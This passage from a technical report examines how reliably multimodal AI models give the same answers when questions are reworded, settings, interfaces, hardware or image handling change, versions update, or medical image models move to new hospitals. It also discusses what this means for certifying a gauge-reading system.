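*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on factual questions and mathematics problems, with several rewordings of each question. It used no images, so its results are not direct evidence about photographs, but its method of checking rewordings is useful for any test of equivalent inputs.

Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by less than 5 points and never by more than 7.3. Individual answers were much less stable. Each answer counted as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and in the worst case a model's marks differed between wordings on nearly 48% of the questions. GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% on one set of arithmetic problems in their original wording, but its marks differed between wordings on 15% of them.

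In one case, the average did not show the changes at all. The second-smallest Qwen3 model got 16.9% of a set of factual questions right, both with the original wording and by majority vote over all wordings. But the majority mark differed from the original mark on 23% of the questions.

### Results for newer models

Newer models still have an accuracy gap between text and images, though it is small for the best ones. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaces some words in a question with pictures of what they mean. Gemini-3-Flash had the smallest gap, at 4.2%, while InternVL2-8B, a much older open model, had one of 47.4%. Replacing more words generally widened the gap, from 13.5 points with one picture to around 20 with several.

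A gap of 4.2% would be acceptable in many products, but it is a difference in accuracy, so it gives only a lower limit on how many answers changed.

### Deciding which inputs are equivalent

All these tests depend on correctly deciding which inputs should get the same answer. To decide this for reworded questions, Faghih and colleagues used one language model to write the rewordings and a program to discard those too close to the original. The same model then judged whether each remaining rewording asked for exactly the same information as the original, and a second model checked that the two questions implied each other. Finally, people checked about 1,250 pairs, with 92% to 98% agreement depending on the question set.

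That is careful work, but even a small error rate can affect many questions. If 5% of rewordings change the meaning and a tester uses five for each question, about 23% of the questions will have at least one faulty rewording, and a perfect model could appear inconsistent on all of those. The researchers repeated their analysis with stricter checks and reached the same conclusions, so faulty rewordings probably don't explain their results. A standard that required 99% agreement would need a set of questions with far fewer faulty rewordings.

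Rendering text as an image does not fully avoid this problem. The words stay the same, but a page also has a font, a layout and a resolution, and the tester has to decide how far each may vary. Van Sprang and colleagues left out questions longer than 800 characters and those with mathematical notation, which may have more than one correct transcription. This was sensible for their purpose, but it means their scores apply to short, plain text. A real maintenance manual has tables, two columns and footnotes, and readers need a number's position in a table to know which pump it belongs to.

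Defining equivalence by similarity doesn't work well either. A model should give the same answer for a page at 200 DPI as at 190, and the same at 190 as at 180. Enough of these steps make the page unreadable, although no single step looks important. A standard therefore needs a fixed limit, such as the lowest resolution at which a certain share of people can still answer the question.

Photographs are harder still. In a smaller experiment, van Sprang and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about chess positions. GPT-5-mini was right 96.4% of the time when it received the position as text, 94.0% with a flat diagram and 61.5% with a photograph of a real board. Guessing would give about 50%. The text lists each piece and its square, but in a photograph taken from the side, one piece can partly hide another. Hidden pieces can't be the whole explanation, though, because answers sometimes differed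 between forms even when the model had recognised the position.

A photograph can also carry information that its caption lacks. The caption "Gauge 3 shows 4.2 bar" is equivalent to a photograph of the gauge for a worker who wants to know the pressure, but not for one who wants to know whether the glass is cracked. A caption can be more exact than the photograph, too, since nobody can read 4.23 bar from a dial with marks every half bar. Equivalence therefore depends on the question and the tolerance, so a standard can't list "photograph and caption" as equivalent without specifying both.

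*XModBench* extends the idea of "the same content" to items that merely refer to the same thing. For music, it matches album covers, sound clips and genre names. For singers, it matches portraits, songs and names. A model needs different knowledge to recognise a singer's face and voice, so a low score may mean that it never learned the face rather than that it reasons inconsistently.

Testers could show each form of an item to a different group of people, with each group seeing only one form, and keep the item only if nearly everyone in every group gives the same correct answer. This would cost more than an automatic check, and it could remove difficult photographs that workers do take in practice. Testers should report how many items they removed and why. They could also use the removed photographs in a separate test of whether the model returns "unreadable".

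### Explanations and attempts to close the gap

One explanation is the modular design of most multimodal models. According to *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), these models compress an image into a series of tokens, the small units a language model works with, before combining it with the text. Images often take up many more tokens than the words they replace, but *TokenSwap* found that longer inputs alone changed accuracy by no more than one point.

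A second explanation is based on how models represent inputs internally, as long lists of numbers. Van Sprang and colleagues compared these lists for 1,000 images and their written labels. In models with higher consistency scores, the lists for an image and its own label were more alike, relative to other labels. This is a correlation, and better training might improve both similarity and consistency. To show a cause, researchers would have to make the lists more alike and see whether consistency improves.

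Training data may matter too. Miao and colleagues trace the preference for text to the language models that most multimodal models are built on. However, the models they tested that had been trained on text and images together from the start did worse overall. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on conversations that mix modalities reduces the differences between directions. They cite EchoInk-R1, which is Qwen2.5-Omni trained further on less mixed data. Its average accuracy was slightly higher than the original's, but its results varied more across the six versions. This is a single comparison, and companies publish little about their training data.

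The simplest remedy, telling the model to copy out the text before it answers, has mixed results. On the equation puzzles, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy with pictures by 10.1 points, but on MMLU it lowered the same model's accuracy by 3.5 points and DeepSeek-VL2-Small's by 13.1. Builders should test the instruction on their actual task before using it.

Faghih and colleagues tested rewording by having models write their own versions of a question before answering it. The share of correct answers rose for six of seven models, which they count as an improvement. But some models also gave many more wrong answers because they declined less often. GPT-3.5-turbo's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong ones rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. In a boiler house, reporting a gauge as "unreadable" is much safer than reporting a wrong pressure, so the extra correct answers would not justify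 the extra wrong ones.

Training looks more promising. *Reading, Not Thinking* trains a model on pictures of questions, each paired with the reasoning the model wrote when it received the same question as text. Accuracy with pictures then matched or exceeded accuracy with text, without changes to the model's architecture or outside data. The gap between the two formats had varied with the task and the data, so success on the paper's test questions may not carry over to scanned maintenance records. A supplier who uses this method should rerun both forms of each test question and publish the all-correct rate.

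## The same model with different settings and interfaces

A supplier can publish a good all-correct rate for a model, and a buyer can still get different answers from a model with the same name, because the supplier tested it with particular settings, through one interface, in one week. The builder of the gauge reader may choose a lower image resolution or turn on the model's reasoning step, and the company that hosts the model may change the computers it runs on.

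### Chat and API access

In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of reaching OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant: the ChatGPT website, where most people use the model, and the API, which most testers use. They tested both with web search on and off, and asked 401 multiple-choice questions three times in each of the four conditions. They collected all 4,812 answers within a week. The questions included 198 from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 203 from SafetyBench, a test on safety topics. None used images, so the results are only indirect evidence about photographs of dials.

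A question counted as inconsistent if the three runs did not all select the same answer. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals.

| Question set | Web search | API | Chat website |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | off | 13.1% (8.4–17.8) | 14.7% (9.8–19.7) |
| BBQ | on | 19.2% (13.7–24.7) | 21.2% (15.5–26.9) |
| SafetyBench | off | 6.4% (3.0–9.8) | 12.3% (7.8–16.8) |
| SafetyBench | on | 12.8% (8.2–17.4) | 8.4% (4.6–12.2) |

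Search made answers less consistent overall, a statistically significant effect (p = 0.004). The overall difference between the website and the API was not significant (p = 0.071), so the gaps of about 2 points on BBQ could easily be chance. On SafetyBench, the API was more consistent without search and the website was more consistent with it. A separate analysis found this reversal significant, but it was exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests, so it should be repeated before a standard relies on it.

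Comparing individual answers gives better evidence that the interface matters. On SafetyBench without search, two API runs disagreed 4.3% of the time, two website runs 8.2%, and an API run and a website run 10.3%. If both interfaces gave each answer with the same probability, the three rates would be about equal. Across all conditions, the odds of disagreement were about 1.5 times as high for runs on different interfaces as for runs on the same one (p = 0.002).

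Accuracy also varied with the interface and the search setting. On SafetyBench without search, the website scored significantly lower than the API, by 2.6 points. Turning on search cut the API's score from 88.5% to 80.6%, below the website's 84.4% with search. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise 88.5% for a product that runs with search on and scores 80.6%. On BBQ, the website scored 2.8 points below the API without search, but the difference between the interfaces was not significant with or without search.

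The model refused to answer only four of the questions, and it never refused the same question in all three runs of a condition. A gauge reader would be similarly inconsistent if it called a photograph "unreadable" on Monday and read the same photograph as 6 bar on Tuesday.

The study can't show which part of the website changes the answers, because Encarnación and colleagues deliberately tested each interface as customers get it. The website adds both its own instructions and its own moderation.

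### With the reasoning step on

Many multimodal models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and builders can often switch this off to save time and money. *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two such models on 1,192 yes-or-no questions about X-rays and other scans. It ran three rounds at a temperature of 0.8, which allows some randomness, and counted how often all three answers agreed.

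| Model | Agreement, reasoning off | Agreement, reasoning on | Accuracy, off | Accuracy, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.08% | 78.27% | 72.12% | 72.93% |
| Seed1.5-VL | 92.53% | 91.69% | 75.87% | 76.03% |

Gemini's agreement fell by 8.8 points and Seed's by 0.8. With this many questions, the margin of error on each difference is about 2 or 3 points, so Gemini's fall is real, but Seed's may be due to chance. Several of the researchers, including the corresponding author, work for ByteDance, which makes Seed1.5-VL, so an independent repeat would be useful.

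Gemini averaged 381 tokens of reasoning per question and Seed only 75. Longer reasoning gives random choices more chances to change its direction, which might explain the difference, although two models are too few to tell. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would see a gain of less than a point and miss that Gemini now gave mixed answers to more than a fifth of the questions. China's national standard would also hide this, because it averages three runs.

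### Sampling

A model generates its answer one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If the next digit of a gauge reading is either 4, with a score of 2, or 5, with a score of 1, the software picks the 5 about 27% of the time at T = 1 and about once in 22,000 times at T = 0.1. At T = 0, it always picks the token with the highest score.

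*Assessing Visual Privacy Risks in Multimodal AI* (2025) compared two temperatures on vision-language models that had to find private information in images. At 0.1, all three runs gave identical predictions, while at 1.0 the models put the same image in different categories. Accuracy could also change with temperature. DeepSeek-VL's score on one task fell from 20% at 0.1 to 12% at 1.0, but Qwen-VL was unaffected.

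A low temperature doesn't remove all variation between runs. In *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro received the same request five times and averaged 73.0% accuracy, with 7 points between its best and worst runs. The paper attributes this to reasoning models still sampling their reasoning at temperature 0. The study had only 43 video clips, so 7 points is a difference of three clips. Qwen3-VL-8B varied much less in *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), where its scores on five tasks had standard deviations below half a point over three runs at temperature 0. These scores are averages, though, so changes in individual answers may have cancelled out.

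### Rounding and server load

Variation at temperature 0 also comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a common 16-bit format. The next number after 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 gives a result that rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078.

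A server usually processes requests from several customers in one batch. The size of the batch can change the order in which the software adds numbers, which can change the last digits of the token scores. Usually this has no visible effect. But *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when two tokens are almost tied, the difference can change which one scores higher. Every later token is then generated from different text.

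The customer cannot control this, because the batch depends on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, as quoted by Simon Willison, identifies varying load as the main reason nearly all hosted language models give varying outputs at temperature 0. msuiche's *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* reports that the company sent one request 1,000 times to a large Qwen3 text model and got 80 different outputs, which were identical for the first 102 tokens. A bare gauge reading is only a few tokens long, so rounding should have few chances to change it unless the model reasons first.

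Yuan and colleagues measured the effect across twelve combinations of graphics processor type, number of processors and batch size, with the models always picking the top-scoring token. In BF16, a small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9 points across the twelve combinations. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero. The 9-point figure is inflated because the contest has only 30 problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model varied by about 1 point. A model without a reasoning step varied by less than 2 points even on the contest.

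Batch size can change the outcome of a close comparison between vision-language models. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) measured how much several training methods improved image captions. When the researchers reran the untrained model with batches of 16 instead of 32, one method's gain hardly changed, but its interval moved from between −0.03 and 2.75 points to between 0.16 and 2.82, so it no longer included zero.

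The company that hosts a model can fix the order of additions, and *Detent* (2026) describes software that does this at close to normal speed. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic models and treats variability as essential to artificial cognition. That argument is easier to make for a writing assistant than for a model that reads a pressure gauge, where only one reading is correct at a time.

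### Fewer bits per weight

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Developers who run a model on cheap hardware often store each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, a practice called quantisation. The product may keep the model's name even though quantisation changes the model's calculations.

Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *BEFORE THE FLIP*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, on 9,000 yes-or-no questions about what a picture contains. Quantising the model from 16 bits to 4 changed 265 answers, or 2.9%, but barely changed accuracy. Every changed answer to a yes-or-no question is either a new mistake or a correction, so the two must have been nearly equal in number. *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) reports the share of answers that switch between right and wrong as the flip rate. A certificate that allows quantisation should limit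 this rate.

It is less clear how quantisation affects robustness. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared the 4-bit and 16-bit versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 100 images chosen because the 4-bit version got them right. The 4-bit version therefore started at 100%, while the 16-bit version started at 97%. Both scored 97% when the images were blurred, so the 4-bit version's drop does not show that quantisation made the model less robust.

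*Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) is a much larger study, covering 16 quantisation methods and ten models that match images to text but do not generate text. Depending on the model, quantisation made confidence scores more accurate and improved resistance to noise, but it lowered performance on data that differed from the model's training data. A quantised gauge reader could therefore pass a test with grainy photographs but do worse than the original model in a new factory.

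### The photograph on its way to the model

Hosted services often shrink a photograph before the model receives it. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, measured how much detail survives by printing random five-character codes in ten sizes on plain backgrounds. The table shows the height of the capital letters that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash could read half the time. The smaller image in the table is about the size of an ordinary phone photograph.

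| Resolution setting | 4096 × 3072 image | 8000 × 6000 image |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13.2 pixels | 26.7 pixels |
| Medium | 9.9 pixels | 19.7 pixels |
| High (same as the default) | 7.5 pixels | 13.2 pixels |
| Ultra high | 5.2 pixels | 10.8 pixels |

If the numbers on a dial are 9 pixels tall in the smaller image, the model will probably read them at the default setting but probably not at the low one. If a new camera takes larger photographs but the worker stands further back, so that the numbers are still 9 pixels tall, the default setting will no longer be enough.

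The two OpenAI models in the study keep large images at full size by default, but the service rejects any image that needs more than 30,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. A photograph of 7680 by 4320 pixels needs 32,400, so a factory that upgrades to cameras of this resolution could get errors instead of readings.

Builders can recover much of the lost detail by cutting the photograph into tiles. On 601 questions about small objects in real photographs, tiling raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 72.4% to 83.5%. Vohra and Xu also looked at questions that a model got right with tiles and wrong with the whole photograph. The two Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer in 43% to 48% of these cases, and the two Claude models did so in 5% to 9%. An operator who relies on stated confidence to catch errors would therefore be much safer with Claude, at least with the prompt and settings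 in this study.

*A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (2026) shows that common image libraries smooth a picture in different ways when they shrink it, so the pixels can differ even when the final size is the same. JPEG compression can also change the pixels, because it saves space by discarding detail that people hardly notice. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) found that the choice of JPEG quality can change the ranking of closely matched models. It recommends using a fixed quality or, better, a lossless format.

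### Instructions and silent updates

Most products put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the builder, before whatever the user sends. Few studies have directly measured its effect on vision-language models. The nearest evidence comes from *MYOPIA* (2026), which tried up to ten wordings of the ordinary prompt. On a set of traffic signs, the wording determined whether one of the three models did better with a direct question or a series of smaller ones. Until a test shows otherwise, a builder should assume that editing the system prompt can change the model's readings.

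Updates are harder to control because the customer may not know about them. Some API names always point to the newest version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 through one such name twice, two months apart. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

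A dated name should prevent this, but it may not always be enough. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested a fixed version of a model in June and again in August. One component of its bias had halved, while a closely related one was unchanged. The model's use of its reasoning step had also risen, from 59% of runs to all of them. The paper attributes these changes to the serving layer, the host's software around the weights, which customers have no setting to hold constant.

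*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that an effect measured with a date-stamped version of GPT-4o was strong in eight runs in May but exactly zero in eight runs in June. The paper calls an unannounced update the only plausible explanation. That may be right, but a fault in the test software could also produce eight exact zeros, and only OpenAI could settle the question.

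### What a certificate could apply to

*Detent* treats a model's output as a function of the prompt, the random seed, the code and weights, the deployment (the software and processors that run the model) and the state of the batch. These factors are a useful checklist for a certificate, which could hold more or fewer of them constant.

| The certificate applies to | What it fixes | What can still change a reading | When a retest is due |
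|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | The numbers learned in training | Temperature, precision, image size, instructions, the host's computers | When the developer changes the weights |
| A dated version with fixed settings | The weights, temperature, reasoning setting, precision and image resolution | The builder's instructions and image handling, unannounced changes by the host | When the version or a listed setting changes |
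| The whole product | The version, settings, instructions, camera, app and checks on the answer | Use outside the declared conditions, unannounced changes by the host | When any part that can affect a reading changes |

If the weights are certified, one test serves everyone who uses the model. This suits open models, because a builder can verify that its copy is identical to the tested one. But users could infer little from the certificate about how accurately the model reads images, because the same weights can read a dial at one image setting and miss the numbers at another.

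A dated version with fixed settings better matches what laboratories test in practice. Several builders could share the result if they all keep those settings. For a hosted model, the host would have to confirm the precision and promise to announce changes to its software, because outsiders can't inspect either.

The boiler-house operator needs a certificate for the whole product, because only that covers the path from the dial to the number on the screen. This is also the most expensive choice, because twenty builders using the same model would each have to run their own test, and a change of camera could require a new one. A sensible compromise would be to certify the product but let builders use shared tests of the dated version to rule out unsuitable models early.

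Some items on the checklist can vary. For example, the operator can let the batch vary if the failure rate still stays below the limit. Testers then have to send their photographs at different hours and on different days, so that the test covers both busy and quiet servers. This doesn't work for updates, because testers can't test a version that doesn't exist yet.

### Retesting, and the price of a frozen model

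After an update, a company that follows AIST's guidelines reruns a permanent set of regression tests. *RADE* (2026) proposes adding a fresh set with changed conditions. It also suggests measuring the share of requests for which the type of outcome changes between versions, for example from answering a request to referring it to a person. This would show if a gauge-reading system had started labelling more dials "unreadable", but not if a reading had changed from 4 bar to 6, so testers also have to compare the readings.

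Testers also need to know how often the old version gives different answers to the same input. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites rates of 2.8% and 7.0% for early GPT models. Suppose the gauge reader changes 3% of its readings when the old version is simply run again, and 5% after an update. On 200 photographs, that is about 6 changes against 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but on 2,000 it is about 60 against 100, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

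Testers have to run the whole permanent set after each update, because nobody knows how to pick out reliably just the photographs that the update puts at risk. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no single warning sign that works across updates. For gauges, rerunning the set is cheap once the photographs and the correct pressures are on file, even with the 11,940 photographs that a guarantee for twenty factories requires. The main cost is taking fresh photographs, which testers still need because a builder who sees the same set after every update will gradually tune the product to it.

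To catch unannounced changes, the operator can send the model the same set of photographs every day. If an update alters 2% of readings, a set of 100 will include at least one altered reading about 87% of the time. The operator might choose mostly photographs that the model has always read the same way, because ordinary variation in the others would cause false alarms. The set should still include a few difficult dials, because an update is more likely to change those readings.

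Freezing the version avoids most retests, but it also keeps its faults. Suppose the certified version misreads fogged dials in low sun and the supplier releases a repair. The operator can then use either a certified model with a known fault or a repaired one without a certificate. The repair may also break something else. In a small manual check of several Claude versions on programming tasks, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that some newer models added text or changed formats in ways that would break the software around them.

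A standard could ease this by classifying changes in advance, as regulators already do for some approved medical devices. A new app layout would need no retest if it did not change the photograph or the instructions. A repair to the model would need testing on the permanent set, a smaller fresh set and extra photographs of the fault it is meant to fix. A new model would need the full test. While a repair is being tested, the builder can keep the certified version running and have the app send every photograph of a fogged dial to a person.

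## Medical image models moved to new hospitals

A gauge-reading model can keep the same version and settings but move to a factory with different lamps, dials and cameras. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model receives in use and the data developers used to train or test it. Medical imaging is a good field for studying it because hospitals use different machines and treat different patients, and researchers have tested the same models at several hospitals.

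### Pneumonia detection at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays, then tested them on images from other sources. The 158,323 X-rays came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network in Indiana.

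Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

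The NIH and Mount Sinai networks each did significantly worse at the other's hospital than at their own. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so a real drop could easily have gone unnoticed.

The network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined NIH and Mount Sinai test images, far above its score at either place alone. The combined score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. A network that recognises the hospital can give every Mount Sinai patient a higher score and rank the combined set well without using any information from the lungs. A program that used only the hospital's pneumonia rate reached an AUC of 0.861.

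A separate network correctly identified the source hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It could do so from the small metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right, but also from most other parts of the image. Another network distinguished images from Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department without error, because the two used machines from different manufacturers. A model can therefore face a distribution shift even within one hospital.

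To test whether networks exploit such clues, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how many of the pneumonia cases came from each of the two hospitals. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the same hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. A buyer who compared the two networks only on new images from the training hospitals would have chosen the one that did worse in Indiana.

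Across the twenty factories, the average hid one bad site. A score on pooled images can even be higher than the score at every individual site, which is another reason to ask for a separate score from each.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Stored images leave out much of what happens in a clinic. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed work and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that used a system to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Social and physical conditions at the clinics affected both the system's performance and the nurses' work. This kind of study can find conditions that nobody in the laboratory thought to include in the test plan, though it can't supply an error rate for a certificate.

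A later study in Thailand, *real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed patients on the national diabetes registry as they came for screening. The system flagged 91.4% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and cleared 95.4% of healthy ones (its specificity). Retina specialists who reviewed the cases flagged 84.8% and cleared 95.5%. So a model can do well in ordinary clinics, and the study's prospective design makes it much better evidence than another test on archived images.

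### Equal test scores, different behaviour

A model can fail at a new site because of its training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a second cause. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many different models that score equally well on the standard test. Which model it produces may depend on the random seed, the number that starts off the random choices in training.

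Researchers trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease, using the same data and design. Only the random starting values of the final training stage differed. The ten models had similar AUCs on the standard test. Their AUCs varied significantly more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data (one-sided p = 0.007), although that set had only 287 images.

On each of the four familiar camera types, the probabilities given by two of the ten models matched the real frequency of disease about equally well. On the unfamiliar camera, the two models differed markedly in this respect, and a clinic could not have predicted the difference from the ordinary test.

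D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in ten models for skin conditions. Accuracy on one skin type varied more between the copies than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), but they call this analysis exploratory. If the result holds up, an inspector could judge one copy fair and another unfair even though the same process produced both.

Large-scale pretraining did not remove the effect. The researchers fine-tuned 30 copies of an image model that had been pretrained on a very large collection. The copies averaged 86.2% accuracy on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On images with altered contrast, they averaged 46.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Two copies disagreed on about 9% of ordinary photographs and on 25% of photographs showing the same kinds of object in unusual settings.

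Standardising a test therefore does not guarantee consistent behaviour under conditions the test leaves out. Suppose a supplier trains the gauge reader twice, and both copies correctly read 98% of the test photographs, which were all taken with phones. On photographs from a helmet camera, one copy might read 95% correctly and the other 80%. If a laboratory tested the first copy on helmet-camera photographs and the supplier shipped the second, the customer could not rely on the result. Tests under a new condition have to be run on the copy that the customer will use.

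More phone photographs would not help much here, because both copies already handle them. The supplier could train several copies and look for conditions where their readings disagree. This doesn't require labelled images, so it is an easy way to decide where to test next. Agreement would prove little, since all the copies might make the same mistake.

### Whether larger pretraining has narrowed the gap

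In pathology, the performance gap between hospitals has narrowed, though no model has closed it, and for X-rays the evidence is mixed. Pathologists examine thin, stained slices of tissue, and every laboratory cuts, stains and scans them a little differently. A pathology foundation model turns a small tile of such an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a simpler program uses the embedding to make a diagnosis. Ideally, two tiles with the same disease get similar embeddings wherever they come from.

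de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured how far ten models fell short of this. For each of 2,000 tiles from five medical centres, they looked at the 50 tiles with the most similar embeddings. Their robustness index divides the number of these neighbours with the same type of cancer by the number from the same centre. If 30 neighbours share the cancer type and 40 share the centre, the index is 0.75.

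Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. The newer Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than the original Phikon's 0.84. A simple program could identify the medical centre from Phikon-v2's embeddings 99.3% of the time, but the cancer type only 83% of the time. When a tile received the wrong cancer type, more than 95% of the closest neighbours that caused the error came from the tile's own centre, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

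Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, extended this to 20 models and 34 medical centres and found weaknesses in all 20. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, one program labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because it had learned to associate that hospital with healthy tissue. Larger models trained on more varied data performed best, as did models trained on images together with written reports. Correcting the embeddings afterwards reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. Some of the researchers work for Aignostics, which develops pathology models and uses this benchmark to show how robust its models are, so results from groups without a product would be welcome.

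Robustness seems to depend more on a model's training data than on its size. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of training data and robustness in the work on 20 models. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) found that robustness stopped improving with size somewhere between 300 and 600 million parameters. They compared twelve pathology models with older networks by sorting similar images into groups and holding out whole groups for the test. The stronger foundation models lost about 0.07 in AUC on average, while the older networks and some early pathology models lost up to 0.36. Holding out groups only imitates a move to another hospital, so the loss in a real move may differ.

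*Real-World Benchmarking and Validation of Foundation Model Transformers for Endometrial Cancer Subtyping* used patients from an independent source. Older networks fell to AUCs between 0.53 and 0.59, barely better than guessing, while the foundation models scored between 0.71 and 0.78. The improvement is large, but these scores are still too low for a hospital to rely on the result alone. The best model averaged 52.5% accuracy across the cancer subtypes.

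Some recent chest X-ray models lose little performance at new hospitals. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* reports losses of 0.9 to 2.7 points of AUC at outside institutions. These small losses can't be attributed to DINOv3, the newest pretraining method in the study, because a network with ordinary pretraining on everyday photographs lost just as little. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of six studies of other scans, also lists mostly small losses, such as a fall from 0.91 to 0.90 for chest CT.

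*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about chest X-rays. Every type of network tested did well on images from the dataset it was trained on and consistently poorly on images from other datasets. The drop in performance depended more on the pair of datasets than on the network. One network had the best results of any on its own dataset but detected only 0.1% of the positive cases in another.

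Part of the disagreement comes from the test sets. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) compared two sources of X-rays, but the outside set had only 79 images and a different mix of diseases. The paper warns against attributing the gap to the hospital alone. A standard for comparing sites has to require test images that are similar in everything except the conditions under study, or at least a report of how they differ.

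Pretraining may not help even on new images from the training collection. In *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*, an ordinary network had an AUC of 0.866 on such images, and no foundation model beat it. Mammo-CLIP, a model trained on images and text, came closest, with an AUC 0.023 lower (p = 0.047). The analysis counted each image three times, once for each training run, so this difference is less certain than the p-value suggests.

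### A limit on the error at a new hospital

Theory can show what a hospital would need to know before it trusts a result from elsewhere. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit for models that answer yes or no. In slightly different symbols, it reads:

E_new(h) ≤ E_old(h) + ½D + J

Here h is the model, E_old(h) is its error rate at the old hospital, and E_new(h) is its error rate at the new one. D measures the distance between the two hospitals' images. J, which the paper calls λ, is the best joint error, meaning the smallest sum of error rates at the two hospitals that any single model of the same type could achieve. If the old error is 5%, ½D is 4 points and J is 3%, the new error can be at most 12%.

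Two models of this type may disagree with each other more often at one hospital than at the other. D is twice the largest difference between the two disagreement rates for any pair of models, so it lies between 0 and 2. Engineers can estimate a related distance by training a program to tell the two hospitals' images apart. If the program can't, the distance is small. This requires images from the new hospital but no diagnoses. In practice, the limit also needs an extra margin because the samples are finite.

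The pneumonia study shows how weak the limit can be. A network could separate NIH from Mount Sinai images almost perfectly, so ½D is close to 1 and the limit allows an error rate of 100%. The pneumonia networks made far fewer errors than that. As with the image-distance metric in Europe's draft standard, a large distance is a reason to test a model but does not show that it will fail.

J is a deeper problem, because nobody can calculate it without correct answers from the new hospital. Suppose two hospitals have exactly the same kinds of X-ray, so that D is zero, but one counts only definite pneumonia as positive and the other also counts possible pneumonia. If their answers differ on 20% of images, any model must be wrong about each of those images at one of the hospitals, so J is at least 20%. A model with a 5% error at the first hospital will have an error of at least 15% at the second.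 Comparing the unlabelled images would not reveal this, because they look the same at both hospitals.

The example is close to real practice. At Mount Sinai, an X-ray was labelled positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the one for the other two sources. A gauge-reading model has the same problem when one factory uses bar and another psi, because photographs of their double-scale dials may be indistinguishable.

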